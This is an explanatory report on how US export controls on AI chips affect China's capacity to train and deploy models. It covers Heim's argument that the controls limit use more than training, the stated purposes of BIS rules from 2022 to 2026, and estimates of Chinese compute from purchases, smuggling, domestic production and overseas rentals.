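# How AI chip export controls affect inference capacity and deployment at scale

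## The argument that chip controls limit use more than training

The researcher Lennart Heim argued around the start of 2025 that US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips do more to limit how widely China can use AI models than to stop it from building ones as good as America's. People usually judge the controls by whether Chinese companies can still build such models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, released versions just within the original limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Related controls stop Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and from ordering AI chips at leading foreign factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

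The argument would explain why Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months after four years of chip controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, an American model, had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag of the best freely downloadable models at four months in the first part of 2026. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. American labs may also have better models that they have not released, which would make the real gap longer.

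Yet some of these companies have had to turn customers away. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions days after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the Asia Society, the developer Zhipu capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at a fifth of their earlier number. It is odd that China would lack the chips to serve such models to customers if it has enough to build them.

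### What the chips do

Building and running an AI model both take computing power, or compute. *Training* sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, before the developer puts it to use. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output. The text a model processes is usually measured in *tokens*, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A developer trains a model once but needs chips to process every token that users send or receive, so the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users and the amount of text each one sends and receives.

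That length has grown. A *reasoning model* works through a problem in writing before it answers, and most of the tokens it produces may be working that the user doesn't need to see. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search and checking the results, and each step requires more inference.

Many Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the parameters and anyone can download and run them (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Whoever runs the model supplies the chips. A company that offers a model as a service and has too few chips can set *rate limits*, which cap the requests or tokens a customer may use in a given period. It can also close sign-ups or let the service slow down. These are all forms of rationing because they limit use by means other than price.

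### The premises

In its shortest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A frontier training run takes a small part of a country's AI chips.
2. Serving users, longer reasoning, research experiments and agents take as many chips as there are.
3. Export controls reduce the total stock of chips that Chinese developers can use.
4. The controls therefore limit mainly the use of models, and their training much less.

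The conclusion also depends on developers protecting the training run and cutting everything else when they are short of chips. A lab that put its paying customers first would instead have less compute to train its next model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1 million chips and its best lab needs 100,000 of them for a training run, which leaves 900,000 for use. If export controls halve the stock, the lab can still do the run, but only 400,000 chips remain for use. The country has lost 50 per cent of its chips but 56 per cent of its capacity for use. In general, if the run takes a share *r* of the original stock and the controls remove a share *c*, capacity for use falls by *c*/(1 − *r*), provided *r* is no larger than 1 − *c*. If the run had needed 600,000 chips, the remaining 500,000 would not have been enough, and the lab would have had to shrink the run or spread it over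 more months.

The argument therefore depends on the size of the training run, and runs have been growing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of GPT-4 in 2023 at about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. A lab also has to fit each run on the chips it has. A run that takes a small share of the national stock may take a large share of one lab's chips, so the first premise can hold for China as a whole without holding for a lab such as Moonshot.

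### Heim's version

Heim, who led work on compute at the research institute RAND, first raised the matter as an open question in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a discussion from the turn of 2025 with the historian Chris Miller and the host Jordan Schneider. He said that nobody should expect controls to have an immediate effect on systems that took around 20,000 chips to train, but that the effect might come at deployment if Chinese users took up the models in large numbers. Reasoning would increase this effect, because an answer that used to take one second might take ten, and the chips producing it can't serve anyone else during that time.

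Heim then described how a chip shortage affects a whole industry. Labs run fewer experiments and learn less from them. A company might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million, so it collects less data and revenue and has less to spend on chips for the next model. Since models now help engineers with AI research, a developer with ten times the compute has in effect ten times as many AI "employees". Through lost revenue and missed experiments, a limit on use today also limits the models that developers can train a few years later. The contrast between use and training is therefore sharpest in the short run.

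In late January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American markets and politicians with its reasoning model R1, Heim and Huang wrote that export controls affect an AI ecosystem more than any individual training run. They also wrote that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on deployment, but gave no breakdown by company. That figure describes firms with plenty of chips, so it is weak evidence of how a firm with few chips would divide them.

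Heim made the fullest statement of this argument in April 2025, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. The essay predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that this would matter less than people supposed. It compares compute to factory equipment: a firm with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many, sell them widely or try out new ones. RAND republished the piece as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), with a chart that gives the United States 77 per cent of compute capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six and a half to one. The text gives a ratio of roughly ten to one, which is the basis for its claim that America can field ten times as many AI workers. The smaller ratio still supports the direction of the argument, but not the tenfold figure, which is its best-known number.

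Heim's argument allows that the controls could also limit training. Heim and Huang wrote that if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips, the controls would hit Chinese frontier development hard. According to the April essay, matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might require 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with more energy and harder engineering. By Heim's account, the first premise may therefore stop being true.

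### Where the premises are open to doubt

Miller pointed out the main problem with the second premise in the same ChinaTalk discussion. Renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, and the large Chinese technology firms, except ByteDance, had not raised their capital spending as American ones had. A chip shortage would normally push rental prices up. Demand may have been low, in which case the controls were limiting a use that few people wanted. The closed sign-ups of 2026 suggest that demand has since caught up, at least for the most popular products.

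The third premise is better supported. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including what it rents abroad. Nobody can observe what that share would have been without controls, but a proposal to relax them gives some idea of the difference. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concluded that the proposed sale of up to 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would raise Chinese processing power by over 250 per cent against its projected baseline for 2026. The percentage depends heavily on the baseline, and against ChinaTalk's count the same chips would add roughly a third. Either increase is large, and IAPS expected the sales to speed up frontier development as well as deployment, which fits poorly with the idea that controls barely constrain training.

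In November 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The delay seems to show harm to training, though it might come from a lack of chips for experiments, the trials a lab runs before it commits to a final training run. Heim lists experiments among the things that a shortage cuts back. The argument risks becoming impossible to refute, because its defenders could blame every late model on missing experiments. A fair test has to measure the effects on final runs, experiments and serving users separately, and count a delay caused by too few experiments as a loss in development.

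### Two contrary views

In *Ban the H20* (2025), Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the US House committee on China, agreed that inference was becoming central and concluded that this favoured China. He pointed out that the controls had been aimed at training, and that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, was still on sale despite having more and faster memory than the banned H100. Generating an answer depends more on moving data from memory than on the speed of arithmetic, so older chips also remain useful for inference, and one a generation old might give 60 to 70 per cent of current performance. Somala added that efficient Chinese software could offset much of the hardware gap, and that China had many idle chips scattered over sites too small for a large training run but adequate for inference. Part of his argument concerned a loophole that Heim and Huang also wanted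 closed, and the H20 rules have changed more than once since. The point about scattered chips does not depend on those rules. If much of China's stock is suitable for inference but not for large training runs, a shortage could affect training first.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, denies that chips are a lasting chokepoint. It argues that smuggling undermines the controls, that better algorithms get more out of each chip, and that advantage increasingly goes to whoever spreads AI through an economy, for which smaller models are often enough. The institute concedes that the controls limit Chinese compute. Its main evidence is DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheap model, which Heim's argument already allows for. The point about smaller models is the more serious challenge because it concerns use. If most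 useful work needs only a modest model, a given stock of chips can support much more use than an estimate based on frontier models would suggest.

### What would settle it

The argument gains support if Chinese models stay close to the frontier while Chinese providers ration a service that people would pay for. Both happened in 2026, but a company can run short of chips for reasons other than export controls. Brookings attributes the shortage at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as to the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has denied that capital is the problem at DeepSeek: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Better evidence would be a Chinese open-weight model that is slow or closed to new users at its own developer but readily available from foreign companies with more chips. The evidence would be stronger still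 if more chips reached China and the labs there served many more people while the gap between the best models stayed the same. That result would be hard to explain unless the controls had limited use more than training.

Evidence of spare capacity in China, whether idle chips or very large volumes served at low prices without rationing, would count against this argument. So would equally severe rationing at American companies, which face no controls. The strongest counterevidence would be good evidence that Chinese labs had postponed or shrunk final training runs for lack of chips while their services carried on as before.

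This evidence has to be estimated, because neither chip counts nor news stories provide it directly. Each estimate uses the one before it, so the work is done in this order.

1. Establish what the US government said the controls were for.
2. Count the chips that Chinese developers can use, including smuggled ones and those they rent abroad.
3. Convert the chips into tokens per second, for a particular model at a speed that users will accept.
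4. Adjust for Chinese gains in efficiency, which get more tokens out of each chip.
5. Adjust in the other direction for reasoning models and agents, which spend more tokens on each task.
6. Compare the result with the market: rate limits, suspended subscriptions, token volumes and prices.
7. Estimate how much compute is left for research experiments, and how many AI workers the stock could run.
8. Add the Chinese models that foreign companies serve on their own chips.
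9. Separate the effect of the controls from other causes of shortage, such as lack of money or a sudden rush of customers.

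## What the US government said the controls were for

The US government introduced the chip controls to keep China's armed forces, weapons designers and security services from getting advanced AI. Limiting the service Chinese companies can offer ordinary users is not the stated chief purpose of any of its main chip rules. Officials began to mention inference as well as training at the end of 2024, but the people who argued that deployment mattered more were mostly researchers and advocates outside government.

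To judge whether the controls worked, a reader has to separate what an agency wrote in a rule from what officials said about it and what outsiders hoped it would do. Each rule also sets a threshold on a measured property of chips, which determines which ones need a licence. What the threshold restricts in practice does not always match the stated reason for the rule.

### October 2022: military use

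The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives their original purpose as restricting China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. Its examples include faster military decisions, autonomous military systems, signals intelligence, weapons design and tracking citizens. Most of these involve inference, or running a trained AI system, but the statement of purpose does not distinguish inference from training.

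Thea Kendler, then the BIS official in charge of export administration, described a broader aim in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). Kendler told companies that the United States would "seek to maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and gave China's efforts to "develop and employ" advanced AI as a clear example of the concern. "Employ" covers deployment, though the uses Kendler then listed were military planning, electronic warfare, facial recognition and disinformation.

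Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. A chip doing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers would just meet this condition. Second, it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast links matter most for training, in which thousands of chips constantly share results, although running a large model across several chips also requires them.

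BIS left out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, which matters most for inference. The threshold was therefore better suited to limiting training than inference, even though most of the harms BIS listed came from using AI. Even the limit on training was easy to get around. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

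### 2023 to early 2025: training, then both

The October 2023 rule closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test. BIS relied instead on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is essentially the same product of speed and bit length, and on *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density test stops designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The rule also covered weaker chips, some with a TPP as low as 1,600.

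BIS (2023) repeated that the controls were meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS also gave a new reason specific to training, that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new threshold limited arithmetic speed, which matters for training and for the part of inference in which a model reads its input, but it still ignored memory bandwidth. The H20 stayed within the limits by pairing fast memory with slow arithmetic.

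When BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it described this memory as critical to both training and inference at scale. BIS therefore acknowledged that inference mattered before DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to reasoning models.

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was again described in terms of training. It would have created a worldwide licensing system with easier access for trusted countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the goal as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving cooperative countries access to the best models and to the large clusters of chips "necessary to train them". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled the unpublished parameters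 of advanced models. Anyone who obtains those parameters can run the model without training it, so this part of the rule addressed use.

The rule never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. On the same day, BIS warned companies about letting Chinese AI models train or run on American chips, but its accompanying policy statement dealt only with training.

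### The H20 and the case for selling

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, but the government told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

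People outside the government made the argument about inference. Somala, Heim and Huang and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the H20 restricted because it was a strong chip for running reasoning models.

The administration reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales in a television interview. He said the United States should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but hold back its best chips.

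The reasoning behind this is that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone, and banning Nvidia's sales would give Huawei a protected market. If the companies buy from Nvidia, their engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia earns money it can spend on research. Huawei loses the sales and the customers who would help it improve its own chips.

This argument holds only if American chips replace Chinese ones. When chips are scarce, a Chinese company may buy every Nvidia and Huawei chip it can get. Nvidia's sales then add to China's total computing power without taking much business from Huawei, whose output depends on how many chips its suppliers can make. China's dependence on American software might still have some value, but it gives Washington leverage only over future deliveries, since chips China already has keep working if sales stop.

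### The H200 rule of January 2026

The administration then allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Until then BIS had reviewed most applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The TPP limit is more than four times the level at which the 2022 rule began to require a licence. Because the new threshold also includes memory bandwidth, it covers the properties that matter most for both training and inference.

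BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain American technological superiority and the national security benefits of leadership in AI. It did not repeat Lutnick's argument about dependence. It kept the military aim, since exporters must certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that no military or intelligence user will get remote access to them.

The rule also sets conditions on quantity. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and the total processing power of a given product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS wrote that the conditions were partly meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is the official statement closest to Heim's concern with the total stock of chips.

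However, the cap only loosely limits that stock. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, for example, exporters could seek licences to send 500,000 to China. AMD's chip would have its own allowance, because the cap applies to each product separately. This calculation also leaves out the chips that China makes, smuggles or rents abroad.

The rule mentions "AI model training and inference" together when it requires buyers who rent out the chips to control who uses them. The threshold and the cap are the same whichever use a buyer intends. A policy designed mainly to restrict deployment would have needed a tighter limit on the number of chips, because a company can serve more users by adding chips of modest performance.

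### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could get around these limits by renting chips abroad. The controls restricted physical sales to China but let Chinese companies use the same chips over the internet, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal basis to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export.

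In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on chip purchases made outside China by Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) reported that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023, even when the buyer was a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. The requirement concerned who owned the chips, so a Malaysian company could still buy them and rent them to a Chinese one.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. Data centres already above it when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips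 sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the abandoned diffusion rule.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100s, roughly what OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, has a TPP of around 125 million, ten times the limit. The rule would therefore cover many clusters that a lab might rent for experiments or for serving users, as well as those used for frontier training runs.

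The rule still leaves slightly more room for inference, which can run at sites too small for a large training run. A Chinese company could rent a few hundred H100s at each of many sites, although it would need more than 130 sites to assemble 100,000. The rule makes this harder by counting data centres as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Companies that serve AI models often balance work between sites in this way.

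BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Its announcement also promised to promote the global adoption of American technology, but did not mention training or inference. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

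The law firm Morrison Foerster went further than the announcement. It described the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need to "develop and deploy" frontier models for military and civilian purposes. This description clearly includes deployment as an aim, but it is the firm's interpretation of the policy.

The rule may even restrict training more than deployment. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. Labs would then have to compete for the limited supply of chips inside China to train their models. The same summary estimates that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, so it has already had commercial effects, but it is too new to show how labs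 will divide their chips between training and inference.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write parts of the policy into law, which would make those parts harder for an administration to reverse. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill addresses the same cloud rentals as the November rule. Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The H200 rule's condition about American supply serves a similar aim through regulation.

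### Whether the rationale moved

The controls came to cover inference more fully, but the government's stated purpose changed less. In 2022 BIS was already worried about the use of AI by China's military and security services. It concentrated on training in 2023, named inference as well from December 2024, and added memory bandwidth to its chip thresholds in 2025 and 2026. The administration that did most to make the thresholds cover inference also approved large sales of chips that are good at inference. The government never declared a goal of limiting how many ordinary people and businesses can use Chinese models.

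Advocates went further, but they emphasized different uses of the chips. Heim and the Institute for Progress stressed inference and deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focused mostly on development, writing in January 2025 that the main question was whether China could get the millions of chips needed to build AI that surpasses almost all humans.

A sceptic could reasonably suspect that supporters of the controls changed the goal once Chinese models had caught up. Heim raised the possibility more than a year before the closed sign-ups of 2026, which partly answers this objection and makes those shortages a fair test of the prediction. The shortages do not show that the controls achieved what the government set out to do in 2022. Heim's argument is about the effect of the controls, which can be important even if it was not the government's first priority.

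### How the aim changes the verdict

By the end of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best public American ones by months, and some popular Chinese services had turned customers away. These facts support different judgments of the controls depending on what the controls were meant to achieve.

| Aim | Who stated it | What the two facts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI from China's military and security services | BIS, in 2022 and 2023 | Little either way, because the state could get chips ahead of paying customers |
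| Hold back the training of advanced models | BIS, in 2023 | Limited success, unless the gap would have been much smaller without controls |
| Keep as large a lead as possible | Kendler | A small lead in models, and perhaps a much larger one in the capacity to run them |
| Limit how widely China can use AI | Heim and other outside researchers | Success, if the controls caused the shortage |
| Keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips | Lutnick | Failure, if the shortage pushes them towards Huawei |

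The H200 sales show how these aims conflict. If 500,000 of the chips reached China, the closed services reopened, and the gap between the best models stayed the same, someone who wanted to limit China's use of AI would call the sales a serious mistake. Someone concerned only with frontier training would see little harm, and Lutnick could call the sales a success if the buyers kept using Nvidia's software and bought fewer chips from Huawei. Someone worried about the Chinese military would need to know who was using the chips, which can't be determined from the number sold or the length of a waiting list.

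## Counting the chips Chinese developers can use

Chinese developers can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 14 per cent of the world total, according to ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, the most detailed public one. Other estimates put China's share at 5 or 10 per cent. The estimates differ mainly because some cover only chips that Chinese companies own, some cover chips inside China, and ChinaTalk's also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

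### A common unit

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of units is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert chips into *H100-equivalents* (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100. Epoch AI uses the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so each one counts as about 0.51 H100e (1,000 ÷ 1,979), and 100,000 count as about 51,000.

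The unit ignores memory, so Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving users.

Even so, H100e is much more informative than a count of chips. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but noted that the gap in computing power would be larger. The Chinese total included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million H20s are worth only about 285,000 H100e.

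### Four sources of supply

ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese developers get through four channels. Each range below is meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
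| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. H20s make up three-quarters of the legally purchased chips but less than half of their computing power. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made by Chinese companies, and Alibaba's chip business is second with about 70,000.

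The figure for rented chips is the least certain. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, adds the values up and repeats this many thousands of times. The largest unknown was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The simulation also allowed for undiscovered deals.

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. If the errors are independent, all four are unlikely to fall at the same end, so the 90 per cent range should be narrower. But the errors may be related, since an analyst who underestimates hidden smuggling may also underestimate hidden rentals. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of training and serving Chinese models, also came to about 2.8 million, though its author warned that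 both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

### Owned, located or accessible

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses a different measure, based on customs records and domestic production. It reports that about 10 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

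This report's own rough calculation illustrates how these shares fit together. Epoch's world total is about 20 million H100e, and 5 per cent of that is 1 million. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings China's share to about 8 per cent. Another 200,000 from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei raises it to 9 per cent, close to the share located in China. Adding ChinaTalk's 1 million rented H100e brings the total to 2.9 million, or 14 per cent. The match with the customs figure may be partly luck, because that figure comes from other data and covers a later period.

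The size of America's lead in AI computing power depends heavily on how it is measured. According to Epoch AI, five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's total, about 13 times as much as Chinese companies own. Measured by where the chips are located, America has about seven times as much computing power as China. The computing power that Chinese developers cannot use is about six times what they can use. Heim's claim that America could field ten times as many AI workers as China therefore depends partly on whether China's rented and smuggled chips are counted.

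Shares also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, and by May Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave around 20 million. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is 19 per cent of the January total but 14 per cent of the May one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so China must add chips at the same rate to keep its share.

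An older figure of 15 per cent, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), still circulates. It is based on where large AI computing clusters are located, but customers in other countries can use many of them remotely. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese part of its cluster figures as a lower bound because so little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

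### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from known cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from them to a central estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk adopted that number, and its own simulation for 2025 gave 312,000 H100e. The simulation had given 240,000 before American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, so one case raised the estimate by 30 per cent.

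ChinaTalk also treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were A100s, each worth only about 0.3 H100e. Epoch converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher central estimate, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of Epoch's two methods was to add up chips that had allegedly gone missing from legitimate supply. Indictments and press investigations point to almost 300,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of it from Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100e. Its central assumption is that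 a quarter of smuggling is detected, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

Epoch also estimated sales inside China. It multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000 H100e. Adding this result to the first would count the same chips twice, once when they leave legitimate supply and again when they reach Chinese buyers, so Epoch blended the two.

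Trade records offer a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Epoch may have already counted some of these chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. This confirms that restricted chips reach such buyers, but the number is far too small to help estimate the total.

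### Rented chips

Renting is even harder to measure, because cloud companies do not publish how much computing power their Chinese customers use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. The upper figure is an estimate of all the computing power cloud companies have left to rent after supplying the leading American labs.

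The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s. At about 2.5 H100e each, those chips add about 37,500 H100e. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity planned in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, but an analyst should count reserved chips only once they are running.

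The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk suggested that the delay in sending data over long distances probably stops Chinese labs from using rented chips for large training runs, but this is doubtful. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre, so their distance from the lab's engineers matters little. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested a likelier obstacle, China's restrictions on sending user data abroad.

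ChinaTalk and King made their estimates before the remote-access rule of November 2026, so the current figure may be lower.

### Chips made in China

The controls reduce China's total stock of chips because Chinese factories so far can't replace the ones it can't import. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, totalling 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, totalling 23 million H100e. On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, because it will make about a quarter as many chips and each will have on average about a seventh of the power.

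High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units before the US restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to get, and the remaining 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

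With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch also considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, and found that Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The controls on memory therefore help stop Huawei from making up for the Nvidia chips that China can't buy.

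The 4 per cent figure compares one year's production at two companies. It is not China's share of the world's chips, which also includes imports, chips from earlier years and those made by other Chinese companies.

### Where counts go wrong

Before counting, an analyst has to choose a date and decide whether to include chips that are Chinese-owned, located in China, or accessible to Chinese developers, and how to treat smuggled and rented ones. Many mistakes come from changing one of these choices partway through. A chip moved from a Malaysian data centre to China may be counted twice, as both rented and smuggled. Most rented chips belong to American or other foreign companies, so anyone who adds them to China's total must subtract them from the total for the owner's country.

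Another common error is to count every chip sold as a working chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch's sales data don't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, though it puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract failed chips either. Ageing chips have little effect on that count so far, because all the A100s China bought before the first controls come to about 62,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of the total. Failures among smuggled chips are a bigger concern because Nvidia won't service them.

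Approval of a sale also doesn't guarantee delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reported that H200 shipments to China had stalled despite the new American policy. ChinaTalk left these chips out, and half a million of them would add about 500,000 H100e.

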